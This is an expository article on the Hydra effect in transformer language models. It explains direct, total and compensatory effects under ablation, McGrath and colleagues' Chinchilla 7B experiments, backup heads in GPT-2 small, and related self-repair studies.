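# The Hydra effect and erasure in ablated transformer layers

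## What do direct effect, total effect and ablation mean in a transformer?

When researchers replace the output of one attention layer in a language model, later layers change their outputs and restore part of the original prediction. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) named this after the mythical monster that regrows its heads, because a later attention layer adds more to the prediction when an earlier one's output is replaced. They also found that late MLP layers (the other main kind of layer) lower the score of the model's top prediction, and lower it less when the output of the attention layer that promoted that prediction is replaced.

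Replacing a component's output in this way is called ablation, and interpretability researchers use it to find which parts of a network matter for a given prediction. They can also leave the network intact and calculate how much each layer adds to the score of the predicted word. Researchers discovered the Hydra effect because these two measures of importance disagree, so understanding it requires knowing exactly what each one measures.

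### A transformer as a sum

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Most such models are decoder-only transformers, in which the computation at each position can use only that position's token and the ones before it. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer brings in information from earlier positions. It runs several attention heads in parallel and adds their outputs together. The MLP layer is a small two-layer network that processes each position separately.

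Neither kind of layer overwrites what came before. Each one adds a vector to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. Write $a^l$ for the output of attention layer $l$ at some position, $m^l$ for the output of MLP layer $l$, and $e$ for the embedding. After the last of $L$ blocks, the residual stream at that position is

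$$z^L = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right).$$

Two operations, together called the unembedding, then turn this vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. First, the final normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, $\sigma$. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the vector's entries, and a fixed gain $G$ then rescales each entry. Second, a matrix $W_U$ converts the result into the logits. Softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials to give probabilities.

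Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division. A layer that raises all the logits equally therefore has no effect on the prediction, although it can appear to contribute a lot if you look at a single raw logit. McGrath and colleagues therefore centre the logits by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary from each one. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the logits (4, 1, 1) and (9, 6, 6) give the same probabilities, and both become (2, −1, −1) after centring. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, also centre their logits, so that a recovery in one token's logit cannot simply come from a shift in all of them.

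McGrath and colleagues track the leading token, the one with the highest logit in the run without ablation, whether or not it is correct. Rushing and Nanda track the token that comes next in the text.

### Each layer's own share

Putting the sum into the unembedding gives

$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma(z^L)}\Big[e + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \left(a^l + m^l\right)\Big] G\,W_U,$$

where $\pi$ is the list of logits. The only obstacle to reading this as a plain sum of contributions is $\sigma$, which depends on the whole residual stream, so that a change in one layer's output rescales everybody else's share as well. McGrath and colleagues remove the obstacle by keeping $\sigma$ at the value it had in the undamaged run. (In a real ablation $\sigma$ does move, and this can itself restore some of a lost logit.) With $\sigma$ constant, the logits are linear in the layer outputs, and the contribution of attention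 layer $l$ to the logit of token $i$ is

$$\left[\frac{a^l}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U\right]_i,$$

after centring. This is the layer's direct effect: what its output adds to the logit through the residual stream alone. Getting the number takes no intervention on the network. The experimenter passes one layer's output through the model's own unembedding, a technique known in the field as the logit lens. The direct effects of all the components, embedding included, add up to the logit.

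Only components at the final position of the prompt can have a direct effect on the next-token prediction. A layer's output at an earlier position has to pass through at least one attention head to affect that prediction.

Removing a layer that contributes 3 to a logit does not necessarily lower the logit by 3. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the final vector is a sum of layer outputs, but every later layer takes the residual stream as its input and transforms it nonlinearly, so a change at one layer alters all the terms after it. Direct effects measured in one run of the network therefore don't predict the result of a second run in which one layer's output is changed.

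### Total, direct and indirect effects

The terms "direct effect" and "total effect" come from the study of causation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) illustrates them with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill may raise the risk through its own chemistry. Pregnancy also makes thrombosis more likely, so the pill lowers the risk by preventing pregnancies. The total effect is the difference in risk between women who take the pill and women who don't, and it includes both paths, which partly cancel. The direct effect is the pill's effect on the risk apart from its effect on pregnancy.

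In a transformer, let $Y$ be the centred logit of the leading token and $u$ the prompt. Let $Z$ be the output of the layer under study, with value $z$ in the undamaged run and $z'$ after replacement. Let $M$ stand for the outputs of all the other layers, with undamaged values $m$. The expression $\mathrm{do}(Z=z')$ means that the experimenter sets $Z$ to $z'$ by force, whatever the network would have computed there. Then

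$$TE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z')) - Y(u)$$

$$DE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z',\, M=m)) - Y(u)$$

$$IE = Y(u \mid \mathrm{do}(Z=z,\, M=m')) - Y(u)$$

where $m'$ stands for the values that the other layers take once $Z$ is $z'$. The total effect is the change in the logit when the experimenter replaces one output and lets everything downstream recompute. For the direct effect the experimenter makes the same replacement but forces every other layer to give the output it gave before. The indirect effect reverses this, with the layer itself intact and the others behaving as though it had been replaced.

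A natural direct effect is hard to measure in people because, as Pearl notes, it would require testing the same people both with and without the treatment. It is much easier to measure in a network, where an experimenter can run the same prompt repeatedly and set any internal value.

The sign of the direct effect depends on how it is defined. As a share of the logit, the direct effect of a helpful layer is positive. As the result of an intervention, it is the change in the logit from removing that share, which is negative, plus whatever the replacement contributes. McGrath and colleagues write the two as equal when the replacement is zero, but they are equal only in size and have opposite signs. Comparisons between direct and total effects are comparisons of size.

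Pearl shows that the total effect equals the direct plus the indirect effect in linear models, but not in general. A transformer is not linear, but this rule still holds exactly for a layer's effect on the logits as long as $\sigma$ stays constant, because the last step is then a plain sum in which the layer's share and the later layers' shares do not interact. The later layers' outputs may depend on the earlier layer's output in complicated ways, but this dependence affects the sum only by changing the later layers' shares. McGrath and colleagues call the total of these changes the compensatory effect.

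### What to put in place of the missing output

A layer's output cannot just be absent, because the layers after it need a vector of the right length. McGrath and colleagues list four main choices for the replacement:

- Zero ablation inserts a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation inserts the component's average output over many prompts.
- Noise ablation adds random Gaussian noise to the input and inserts the output that the component computes from the corrupted version.
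- Resample ablation inserts the output that the same component produced on another prompt, drawn at random.

Zero ablation is the easiest method to implement but the hardest to justify, because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. Unless whole layers were sometimes dropped during training, the later layers will typically never have received a zero vector in place of a layer's output. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zero ablation but includes a rerun under mean ablation. The weakness of noise ablation is that the noisy output still carries some information about the prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, reserve the term "total ablation" for methods whose replacement value is independent of the current prompt. This includes zero, mean and resample ablation, but not noise ablation.

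Mean ablation replaces a layer's output with its average over other prompts, while resample ablation inserts the layer's outputs from other prompts one at a time and averages the effects. Suppose a layer outputs +2 on half of all prompts and −2 on the other half, and a later unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Mean ablation inserts the average, 0, and the later unit outputs 0. Resample ablation inserts +2 in some runs and −2 in others, so the later unit outputs 2 or 0, and the average over runs is 1. Resample ablation also inserts only values that the layer produced on some prompt, whereas the layer in this example never outputs the 0 that mean ablation inserts. A single replacement can have an odd effect, which makes resample ablation noisy, so McGrath and colleagues drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

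Replacing a component's output can do harm beyond the loss of information, even when the replacement is a natural output. Li and Janson distinguish deletion, where the replacement removes the component's information about the prompt, from "spoofing", where it inserts false information, for instance by making later layers respond as if the prompt were different. To measure how much spoofing matters, they searched for the constant replacement that damages a model's performance least, and tested it on GPT-2 small with sentences in which the model has to predict the name of the person who receives something. For the median component, the damage under this best constant was 17.7% of the damage under resample ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 11.1% of that under zero ablation. The test covers only one small model and one narrow task, but in that setting most of a typical component's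 apparent importance came from the replacement rather than the loss of information.

### An example with three layers

Suppose a model has an attention layer A, then a second attention layer B, and finally an MLP layer C. The numbers below are invented contributions to the centred logit of the leading token. We assume that $\sigma$ is constant and that neither the embedding nor the replacement for A contributes anything.

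| | Undamaged run | A replaced, B and C frozen | A replaced, B and C free | A intact, B and C as after the ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Layer B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Layer C | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Logit | 2.3 | −0.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 |
| Change | | −3.0 (direct) | −1.4 (total) | +1.6 (indirect) |

Layer A contributes 3.0 directly to the logit, so ablating it with B and C frozen lowers the logit by 3.0. When B and C can recompute, the logit falls by only 1.4. The difference is 1.6 because B contributes 0.9 more and C subtracts 0.7 less. Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as this difference, the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect. Here that is −1.4 − (−3.0) = 1.6, which equals the indirect effect in the last column.

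McGrath and colleagues had expected a layer's total effect to be at least as large as its direct effect, because ablating a layer removes its own contribution to the logit and may also break later layers that depend on its output. If B had depended on A's output, its contribution might have dropped from 0.5 to 0.1. With C unchanged, the logit would then have fallen by 3.4 instead of 3.0. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage. If a layer's output is used only by later layers, its direct effect is close to zero and its entire total effect is downstream breakage.

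The expectation is reasonable, but it assumes that later layers build on earlier ones and work less well when those fail. The definitions don't require this, because an indirect effect can have either sign, as with the contraceptive pill. In Chinchilla 7B, the model that McGrath and colleagues tested, the direct effect exceeded the total effect for most prompts and layers.

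## What happened when attention layers were ablated in Chinchilla 7B?

McGrath and colleagues came to study self-repair because they wanted to automate ablation studies, which led them to look at how the network's computation changes under repeated ablations.

Chinchilla 7B belongs to DeepMind's Chinchilla family of language models and has 7 billion parameters and 32 blocks. It follows the published Chinchilla recipe, but with less training data to match its smaller size. In each block the MLP layer comes after the attention layer, so ablating an attention layer can already affect the MLP layer in the same block.

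Each prompt gives the subject and relation of a fact but leaves out the object, as in "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should continue with "baseball". The dataset was originally made to test methods of editing facts inside a model, so each record also includes a plausible false object. McGrath and colleagues left out the false objects because they were only interested in how the model recalls facts.

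McGrath and colleagues take all their measurements at the last token of the prompt ("of" in this example), where they follow the centred logit of the leading token. When they ablate a layer, they replace its output only at that position. In a decoder-only transformer, a change at the last position cannot affect earlier positions, so the ablation leaves intact everything the model has computed about Honus Wagner at the tokens of his name. The ablated layer can no longer bring that information to the last position, but a later attention layer can still read it from the earlier positions.

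### Two measures of importance that disagree

For every prompt, McGrath and colleagues calculated the importance of each of the 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers in two ways. Importance by unembedding is a layer's direct effect in the run without ablation. Importance by ablation is its total effect under resample ablation with the 15 replacement prompts.

The direct and total effects correlate poorly except in the late layers. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect is larger.

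Poor correlation alone would not be very surprising, since early layers mainly supply input for later ones and have a large total effect but almost no direct effect. Agreement between the measures near the end of the network is also unsurprising, because few layers remain to respond. No layers follow the last MLP layer, so its total and direct effects can differ only through the final normalisation and whatever the replacement contributes to the logit.

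The total effect is often the smaller of the two, so something in the later layers must be pushing the logit back up. But the total effect is a single number, and it would be the same whether one later layer changed a lot or thirty each changed a little.

### Comparing every layer before and after

To find out where the change happens, McGrath and colleagues combined the two measures. They went through the following steps:

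1. Run the intact model on a prompt (the "clean run") and compute the direct effect of every layer.
2. Pick one layer, $k$, and replace its output at the last position with its output on another prompt. All the later layers recompute.
3. Compute the direct effect of every layer again in this ablated run.
4. Compare the two sets of numbers, layer by layer, and average over the different replacements.

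If $\Delta_l$ is the direct effect of layer $l$ in the clean run and $\tilde{\Delta}^k_l$ is its direct effect after the ablation of layer $k$, then the response of layer $l$ is

$$\tilde{\Delta}^k_l - \Delta_l.$$

The difference must be zero for layers before $k$, because computation in the network only runs forwards. The direct effect of layer $k$ itself should fall to about zero, though rarely to exactly zero, because the replacement is a real output from another prompt and may slightly raise or lower the leading token's logit by chance. Any differences in later layers are responses to the ablation.

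The method measures each layer's output only by its effect on the logit for "baseball", so it can't detect changes in a later layer's output that don't affect that logit.

### Ablating attention layer 18

The published examples show ablations of attention layers with a high direct effect, including layer 18. Averaged over the replacements, the layer's direct effect fell to about zero, as intended, but individual replacements varied a lot. The choice of replacement prompts also matters, because if a replacement prompt were about another baseball player, layer 18 might well promote "baseball" there too, and the ablation would then restore the effect it was supposed to remove.

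Two blocks later, attention layer 20 contributed substantially more to the leading token than it had in the clean run, which made up for part of the loss. It was the layer whose contribution rose in both cases that McGrath and colleagues describe.

Layer 20 can respond to an ablation only through the changed residual stream at the last position, because everything it reads from earlier positions is the same as in the clean run. An attention head forms a query from the vector at the current position and compares it with the earlier positions, which determines where the head reads from. A different residual stream can therefore make the head attend to different tokens. It can also change what the head reads from the last position itself. McGrath and colleagues did not test which of these happens, and they list as an open question what the responding heads react to in the residual stream.

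The other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the layers of a language model are only loosely coupled, with an ablation affecting just a few of the layers after it. The result doesn't establish this because, as they point out, later layers might still need the features that layer 18 normally supplies and might be getting them from layer 20 instead. In that case, the layers would look independent only because layer 20 was a good replacement. They suggest ablating several layers at once to tell these possibilities apart, but they didn't do this.

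In the clean run, many of the MLP layers lowered the leading token's logit. After the ablation they lowered it less, though the pattern of their contributions across depth stayed much the same. McGrath and colleagues suggest that these MLP layers normally erase part of what the attention layers write. The logit recovered both because of the rise at layer 20 and because the MLP layers lowered it less, but only the first is an example of the Hydra effect in the narrow sense.

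McGrath and colleagues call the evidence up to this point "largely anecdotal", which seems right. They picked layers with a high direct effect, where there was most to compensate for, and a couple of examples cannot show how often compensation happens elsewhere. The evidence for how large it is at each depth comes from their next experiment, which ablated every layer on all 1,209 prompts.

### The name and the backup heads in GPT-2 small

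The name "Hydra effect" is also a pun on attention heads. In a footnote, McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't quite fit the myth. The Hydra gained from losing a head, but in the network sometimes only one head grows, and the network as a whole still ends up with less than it had before. The pun also doesn't match the experiment, which ablated and measured entire attention layers rather than individual heads.

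In an earlier study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues worked with GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, and a task they call indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They subtracted the wrong name's logit from the right name's and got an average difference of 3.56.

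They found three heads in the late layers that attend to the right name from the last position and copy it into the prediction. They called these "name mover heads". To check that they had not missed any, they knocked out all three at once by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar. To their surprise, the difference between the two logits fell by only 5%.

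When they searched again for heads with a direct influence on the logits, they found new ones that had taken over the job. They selected the eight strongest and named them "backup name mover heads". In the intact model these eight were a mixed group:

- Four behaved much like the name movers.
- Two attended equally to both names and copied both.
- One paid more attention to the first mention of the wrong name.
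- One seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copy them.

Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model is likely to miss most of these eight backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared two ways of scoring GPT-2 small's heads by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Scoring heads by single ablations in the intact model gave an AUC of 0.60, not much better than the 0.50 of a random ranking. Scoring them by how much their importance grows once the three name movers are removed gave 0.94.

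McGrath and colleagues treat their Hydra effect as the same phenomenon as these backups. The two are clearly similar, since in both experiments the ablation at the last position leaves the information available at earlier tokens, and later attention compensates. But a layer does not correspond exactly to a head, because its direct effect is the sum over its heads. Wang and colleagues also found two heads in GPT-2 small that push against the right name. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) recount in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that these negative heads pushed less strongly when the name movers were ablated. If layer 20 of Chinchilla 7B contains such a head, the layer's contribution could rise without any head taking on a new function. Measurements of entire layers cannot distinguish this from a true backup response.

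### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout produced the backup heads. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's activations to zero at each step. The network can't rely on any single component always being present, so training favors the development of backups. If so, GPT-2 small copes well with an ablation because it was trained with some of its activations missing.

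Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout or stochastic depth, a related technique that skips entire layers at random. McGrath and colleagues still found compensation, and they write that they have disproved the hypothesis that dropout causes it.

The Chinchilla 7B result shows that a network can develop self-repair without dropout, but dropout might still have played a part in GPT-2 small. It might have caused the backup heads there, or strengthened an effect that would have appeared anyway. Settling this would require training the same model with and without dropout. Comparing GPT-2 small with Chinchilla 7B is a poor substitute because the models differ in size, training data and much else.

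Still, the result makes the effect harder to explain. Nobody ablates a model's layers in ordinary use, so spare capacity to compensate for ablation looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights during training, might occasionally break a component by accident. Networks that could cope with this would then do better in training, even if the ability had no use afterwards. They stress that this "natural dropout" is conjecture. They also mention superposition, in which a network represents several features with the same neurons, as a possible alternative explanation.

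The natural-dropout idea assumes that the network has learned to repair itself. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that ablation only removes an opposition that is always present in the intact model. If they are right, training need not have rewarded robustness to damage.

### Which facts were in the prompts?

McGrath and colleagues say they used all 1,209 prompts in the Counterfact dataset, which they credit to Wang and colleagues. Both the number and the credit conflict with other papers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) gives the size of CounterFact as 21,919 records and names Meng and colleagues as its developers. Meng and colleagues' own paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), reports results on 7,500 CounterFact records for GPT-2 XL alone.

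The number matches another file, a smaller collection called Known-Facts that Meng and colleagues released alongside ROME. Ahmad and colleagues, who used it in their own experiments, count 1,209 records in it. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) links Known-Facts to CounterFact by describing a set of 1,209 CounterFact samples that GPT-2 XL completes correctly.

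McGrath and colleagues probably used Known-Facts, because the count matches. But they describe records with a true and a false object, which is the format of CounterFact, while Known-Facts contains only true facts according to Ahmad and colleagues. The experiment used only the subject and the relation, so the prompts could have come from either dataset.

If the prompts are the known facts, the sample is easier than "the full Counterfact dataset" suggests, because it contains only facts that a model with 1.5 billion parameters already gets right. Chinchilla 7B is several times larger, so its predictions on these prompts may be more confident than on factual prompts in general. Compensation may not be as strong when the model is less confident.

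These prompts also may not all test recall. A model can guess that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden without knowing anything about the person. Saynova and colleagues inspected the 1,209 samples and judged that 510 were likely to rely on shortcuts like this. They also found 365 whose subjects had so few Wikipedia page views that GPT-2 XL was unlikely to have memorised the fact. The two groups may overlap, and a larger model may know more of the answers.

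None of this undermines the finding that later layers compensate, because McGrath and colleagues track the leading token however the model arrived at it, but it does matter for their description of the results as a study of factual recall. In experiments on GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, Saynova and colleagues found that late MLP layers at the last position were critical when the model guessed or used a shortcut, while middle MLP layers mattered more for exact recall. Late MLP layers at the last position are also where McGrath and colleagues saw opposition to the leading token. Their analysis does not separate recalled facts from guesses, so it doesn't show whether that opposition differs between the two.

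## How much of the lost prediction is restored, and at which depth?

To measure compensation across the whole network, McGrath and colleagues ablated each layer of Chinchilla 7B in turn, on every prompt, and summarized the response of all later layers to each ablation as a single number.

### Adding up the responses

This number is the compensatory effect. When the ablated layer is attention layer $k$, the compensatory effect is the sum of the changes in direct effect over all the layers that come after it:

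$$CE_k = \sum_{l=k+1}^{L}\left[\tilde{\Delta}^k(a^l) - \Delta(a^l)\right] + \sum_{l=k}^{L}\left[\tilde{\Delta}^k(m^l) - \Delta(m^l)\right]$$

As before, $\Delta$ and $\tilde{\Delta}^k$ are a layer's direct effects in the clean run and after ablating layer $k$, and $L$ is 32. A positive total means that, after the ablation, the later layers together raise the logit more or lower it less.

The first sum covers the attention layers and starts at $k+1$, because the experimenter has overwritten attention layer $k$. The second covers the MLP layers and starts at $k$, because the MLP layer in the same block can already respond to the ablation. If the ablated layer is an MLP layer, both sums start at $k+1$.

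The paper is slightly inconsistent about the input to the MLP layers. In the equations that introduce the model, each MLP layer reads the residual stream as it was before the attention layer in its block added anything, so it couldn't respond to an ablation in its own block. McGrath and colleagues later state that the MLP layers follow the attention layers, and give this as the reason for the different starting points. The formula works for either design, since a layer that cannot respond adds zero to the sum.

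If the final normalisation stays constant and the replacement contributes nothing to the logit, the change in the logit is

$$-\Delta(a^k) + CE_k.$$

In the earlier three-layer example, the later layers restored 1.6 of 3.0 logits, or 53%. Rushing and Nanda break down self-repair in almost the same way for single attention heads, but add a term for the change in the final normalisation.

A compensatory effect of 0.1 may come from one layer changing by 0.1 while the others do nothing, or from some layers raising the logit by 2.0 while others lower it by 1.9. The sum is the right quantity for finding the effect on the prediction, but it indicates little about how much the network's computation has changed.

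### Fitting a line at each layer

With 32 attention layers, 32 MLP layers and 1,209 prompts, the experiment gives 77,376 pairs of direct and compensatory effects. For each attention layer, McGrath and colleagues fitted a linear regression to its 1,209 pairs:

$$CE = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta + \text{error}$$

The slope $\beta$ is the number of additional logits the later layers restore for each additional logit the ablated layer had contributed. The explained variance measures how closely the prompts follow the line. It is 100% if every prompt lies exactly on the line, and 0% if the direct effect doesn't help predict the compensation.

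Suppose the slope is 0.7 and the line passes through the origin. On a prompt where the ablated layer contributed 2.0 logits, the later layers typically restore 1.4, and the logit falls by the remaining 0.6. The explained variance only indicates how far individual prompts stray from the 1.4, and isn't used in this calculation.

Explained variance can be high even when repair is weak. The following invented figures, for two layers with four prompts each, show this.

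| Direct effect of the ablated layer | Logits restored, layer P | Logits restored, layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| **Slope** | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| **Explained variance** | 100% | 38% |

After layer P is ablated, the later layers' response is predictable but restores little, and 90% of layer P's contribution is still lost on every prompt. After layer Q is ablated, the later layers restore 7 of the 10 logits in total, but the amount per prompt is hard to predict. On the first prompt, they restore more than layer Q had contributed.

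The share restored depends on the intercept $\alpha$ as well as the slope. With a slope of 0.7 and an intercept of 0.6, the later layers would restore all 2.0 logits in the example above. McGrath and colleagues infer from slopes below one that the ablations still have a non-zero total effect. This is reasonable if the lines pass near the origin, but their text doesn't give the intercepts.

### From the first layers to the last

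McGrath and colleagues state only three quantitative results from this experiment: 92% of variance explained at layer 23, slopes below one at all layers past layer 13, and restoration of about 70% at middle layers. The slopes and explained variance for the other attention layers appear only in plots, as do the direct and compensatory effects in logits and all the results for ablated MLP layers.

Early layers have almost no direct effect, so by the formula above, their large total effect comes almost entirely from changes in what later layers contribute. The term "compensatory effect" is misleading at this depth, because there is almost no direct contribution to compensate for. If the logit falls after such an ablation, the "compensatory effect" is negative and measures the damage from downstream breakage. Early damage can also be lasting in other kinds of transformer. *Is One Layer Enough?*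 (2026) found that the performance of TabPFN(2.5), a model that makes predictions from tables of data, typically did not recover after interventions on early layers.

Early layers have little direct effect, which also makes it hard to say what share of their contribution the network restores. If a layer contributes 0.02 logits and the later layers happen to change by 0.1, the calculated share is 500%. Rushing and Nanda had this problem when they measured self-repair as a fraction of the direct effect. A few extreme ratios dominated their averages, so they kept only the 2% of tokens on which a head had its largest direct effect and capped the ratios between 0 and 100%. A regression doesn't divide prompt by prompt, but its slope is just as hard to interpret if the direct effects are all close to zero. This may be why McGrath and colleagues make their claim about slopes only for layers past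 13.

At intermediate depths, the compensatory effect rises roughly linearly with the direct effect. The relation is tightest at layer 23, nearly three quarters of the way through the network, where a linear fit explains 92% of the variance. McGrath and colleagues singled out this layer because its value is the highest of the 32 attention layers, so 92% is not typical of the network. It is still remarkably high, because it means that across 1,209 prompts about different people, places and products, the direct effect of one attention layer is nearly enough to predict the combined response of the nine attention layers and ten MLP layers after it.

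The correlation disappears again in the very last layers, which have few layers after them. After the last attention layer, only the MLP layer in the same block can respond.

Strong compensation can make direct and total effects correlate poorly, as they do in most layers, even when direct and compensatory effects have a close linear relation. If the later layers restore 70% of each direct effect, differences in direct effect between prompts shrink to 30% of their size in the total effect, but the scatter around the line remains in full. With a slope of 0.7 and an explained variance of 92%, the direct effect would account for about 68% of the variance in the total effect. With the same slope but an explained variance of 50%, it would account for about 16%. (Both calculations ignore the normalisation and the contribution of the replacement.) A researcher who ranked prompts by total effect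 would then learn little about which prompts the layer had contributed to most.

### About 70% at the middle layers

Past layer 13 all the slopes are below one, so the later layers restore less than one logit for each additional logit the ablated layer contributed. McGrath and colleagues report that attention and MLP responses together restore about 70% of the reduction in the logit at the middle layers, where the effects are strongest. They must mean the reduction that would have occurred if no later layer had responded.

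The 70% figure appears only in the paper's conclusion, without a calculation or a list of the layers it covers. It probably summarises the slopes. If so, it describes a trend across prompts rather than the average share restored per prompt. It is best read as a rough estimate for the middle layers of one model.

Language models do not restore a fixed share of the lost prediction. Rushing and Nanda reject the rule that 70% of every late attention head's direct effect is restored. In the models they tested, the share varied between heads and, for a single head, from token to token. This is compatible with the regular trend found for whole layers, because a layer can follow a trend while its heads differ from one another, and the two studies used different models and texts. The share can also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found that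 in Pythia, a family of openly released models, the smallest model they tested restored all of a direct loss of 0.5 logits, while the largest restored about a quarter of the same loss.

A slope of 0.7 can also arise without another component taking over 70% of the work. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which an early component contributes $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by contributing $-0.7x$. Removing the early component also removes this response, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. With $x = 2.0$, 1.4 is restored and 0.6 is lost, as in the regression example. A backup layer that contributed nothing in the clean run and 1.4 after the ablation would produce the same direct, compensatory and total effects.

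In the network with a backup layer, the two components together contributed 2.0 logits in the clean run and 1.4 after the ablation. In the network with an opposing component, they together contributed at most 0.6 logits in the clean run and nothing after the ablation. "Restored" doesn't fit this second case well, because the 1.4 logits never reached the output. The 70% figure for Chinchilla 7B includes both kinds of response.

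### What the straight line means

McGrath and colleagues describe the effects as approximately linear, based on a regression across prompts in which later layers restored more where the ablated layer had contributed more. But they replaced the layer's entire output on each prompt, so the regression cannot show whether removing half of the output on a given prompt would produce half of the response.

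Testing this requires varying the strength of the intervention. Ahmad and colleagues did so for individual neurons and similar small units, on a task in which the model judges statements as true or false. Within the range of natural activations, most of the later units they tested changed their contribution almost in proportion to the strength of the intervention. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) reports a similar result from Patrawala and colleagues, who found that the next layer's correction scales with what the previous layer wrote, and that the correction is concentrated in adjacent layers.

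These results make it more plausible that the line in Chinchilla 7B reflects a proportional response and not just a difference between easy and hard prompts. They don't establish this, because another property of the prompt could increase both the direct effect and the compensation. For instance, when the answer is very predictable, layer 23 might have a large direct effect and later layers might compensate well, without the direct effect determining the amount of compensation.

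### From attention to MLP layers

McGrath and colleagues plotted the responses of the attention and MLP layers separately for some of the ablated layers. Changes in the direct effects of attention layers contribute considerably more to the response when the ablated layer is early in the network than when it is late. By layer 22, the MLP response is the more predictive of the two, and at layer 23 almost all of the response is in the MLP layers, which lower the leading token's logit less than they did before the ablation.

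McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to "the Hydra effect", but the compensatory effect in their regression includes both the attention and the MLP responses. By their own account, the attention layers contribute very little at that depth, so the paper's best-known number is mostly a measurement of weaker MLP erasure. Taken literally, the attribution would mean that another attention layer reliably compensates for layer 23, and the breakdown shows hardly any of that. Elsewhere in the same passage they credit both responses, so they seem to be using "Hydra effect" loosely to mean self-repair in general.

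The shift may occur because only particular attention layers can compensate. In the published examples, most of the attention response came from layer 20, which cannot respond to an ablation at layer 22 or 23 because it has already run. If few of the later attention layers can compensate, most of the response would have to come from the MLP layers. This is a guess, since McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same heads compensate in different contexts. Later ablations also leave fewer attention layers to respond, but that probably doesn't explain the shift, because the number of MLP layers shrinks at the same rate. An ablation of attention layer 18 leaves 14 attention layers and 15 MLP layers that can respond, and an ablation of layer 23 leaves 9 and 10.

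The evidence for the shift is also less exact than it might be, because a response can be more predictive without being larger. The MLP response could follow the direct effect very closely while restoring only a little, like the response to layer P in the table. Separate slopes for the attention and MLP responses would show how much each kind of layer restores. The compensatory effect is the sum of the two responses, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. For example, an overall slope of 0.7 might consist of 0.05 from attention and 0.65 from the MLP layers. Explained variances do not add up in this way, so the 92% cannot be divided between the two.

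Even with separate slopes, the split between attention and MLP layers would not be the same as the split between backup and release of erasure, because attention heads can also relax their opposition, as the negative heads in GPT-2 small did. Gupta and colleagues sort the responses by what the components do. They first identify the copy-suppression heads, which are attention heads that lower the score of a token the model is already favouring. They then write the loss at the output as

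$$H = D - R - B - N,$$

where $D$ is the direct contribution that the damaged heads lose, $R$ is the amount by which the copy-suppression heads relax, $B$ is the net change in all the other heads and MLP layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. A rise in an attention layer's direct effect can fall under $R$ or $B$ in this scheme, depending on which of its heads changed. The scheme has the opposite weakness for MLP layers, because $B$ includes any MLP layer that merely erases less. Neither way of dividing the sum fully separates a component that takes over lost work from one that stops opposing it.

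## Does the effect appear in other model families and sizes?

The figure of about 70% comes from one model completing simple factual statements. Other researchers have found some form of self-repair in seven more families of language models. But they ablated attention heads or single neurons rather than whole layers, so their results extend the original finding without repeating the experiment.

### Single heads on ordinary text

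There were two reasons to doubt that the Chinchilla result would generalise. The factual prompts are short and often have one obvious answer, unlike most text. Replacing a whole attention layer's output is also a drastic change, which might cause responses that a smaller ablation would not. Rushing and Nanda addressed both concerns by ablating one head at a time on text from The Pile, the large collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They tested Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. Most runs covered a million tokens, with fewer for Llama-7B.

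They used resample ablation and measured self-repair as before, by subtracting the change in the head's own direct effect from the change in the logit. If the head was lowering the logit before ablation, compensation gives a negative number.

Many heads in Pythia-1B had a smaller effect on the logit when ablated than their direct effect would predict, averaged over all tokens. This was true even of heads in the last layer. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel within a block, so only the final normalisation can respond when a last-layer head is ablated.

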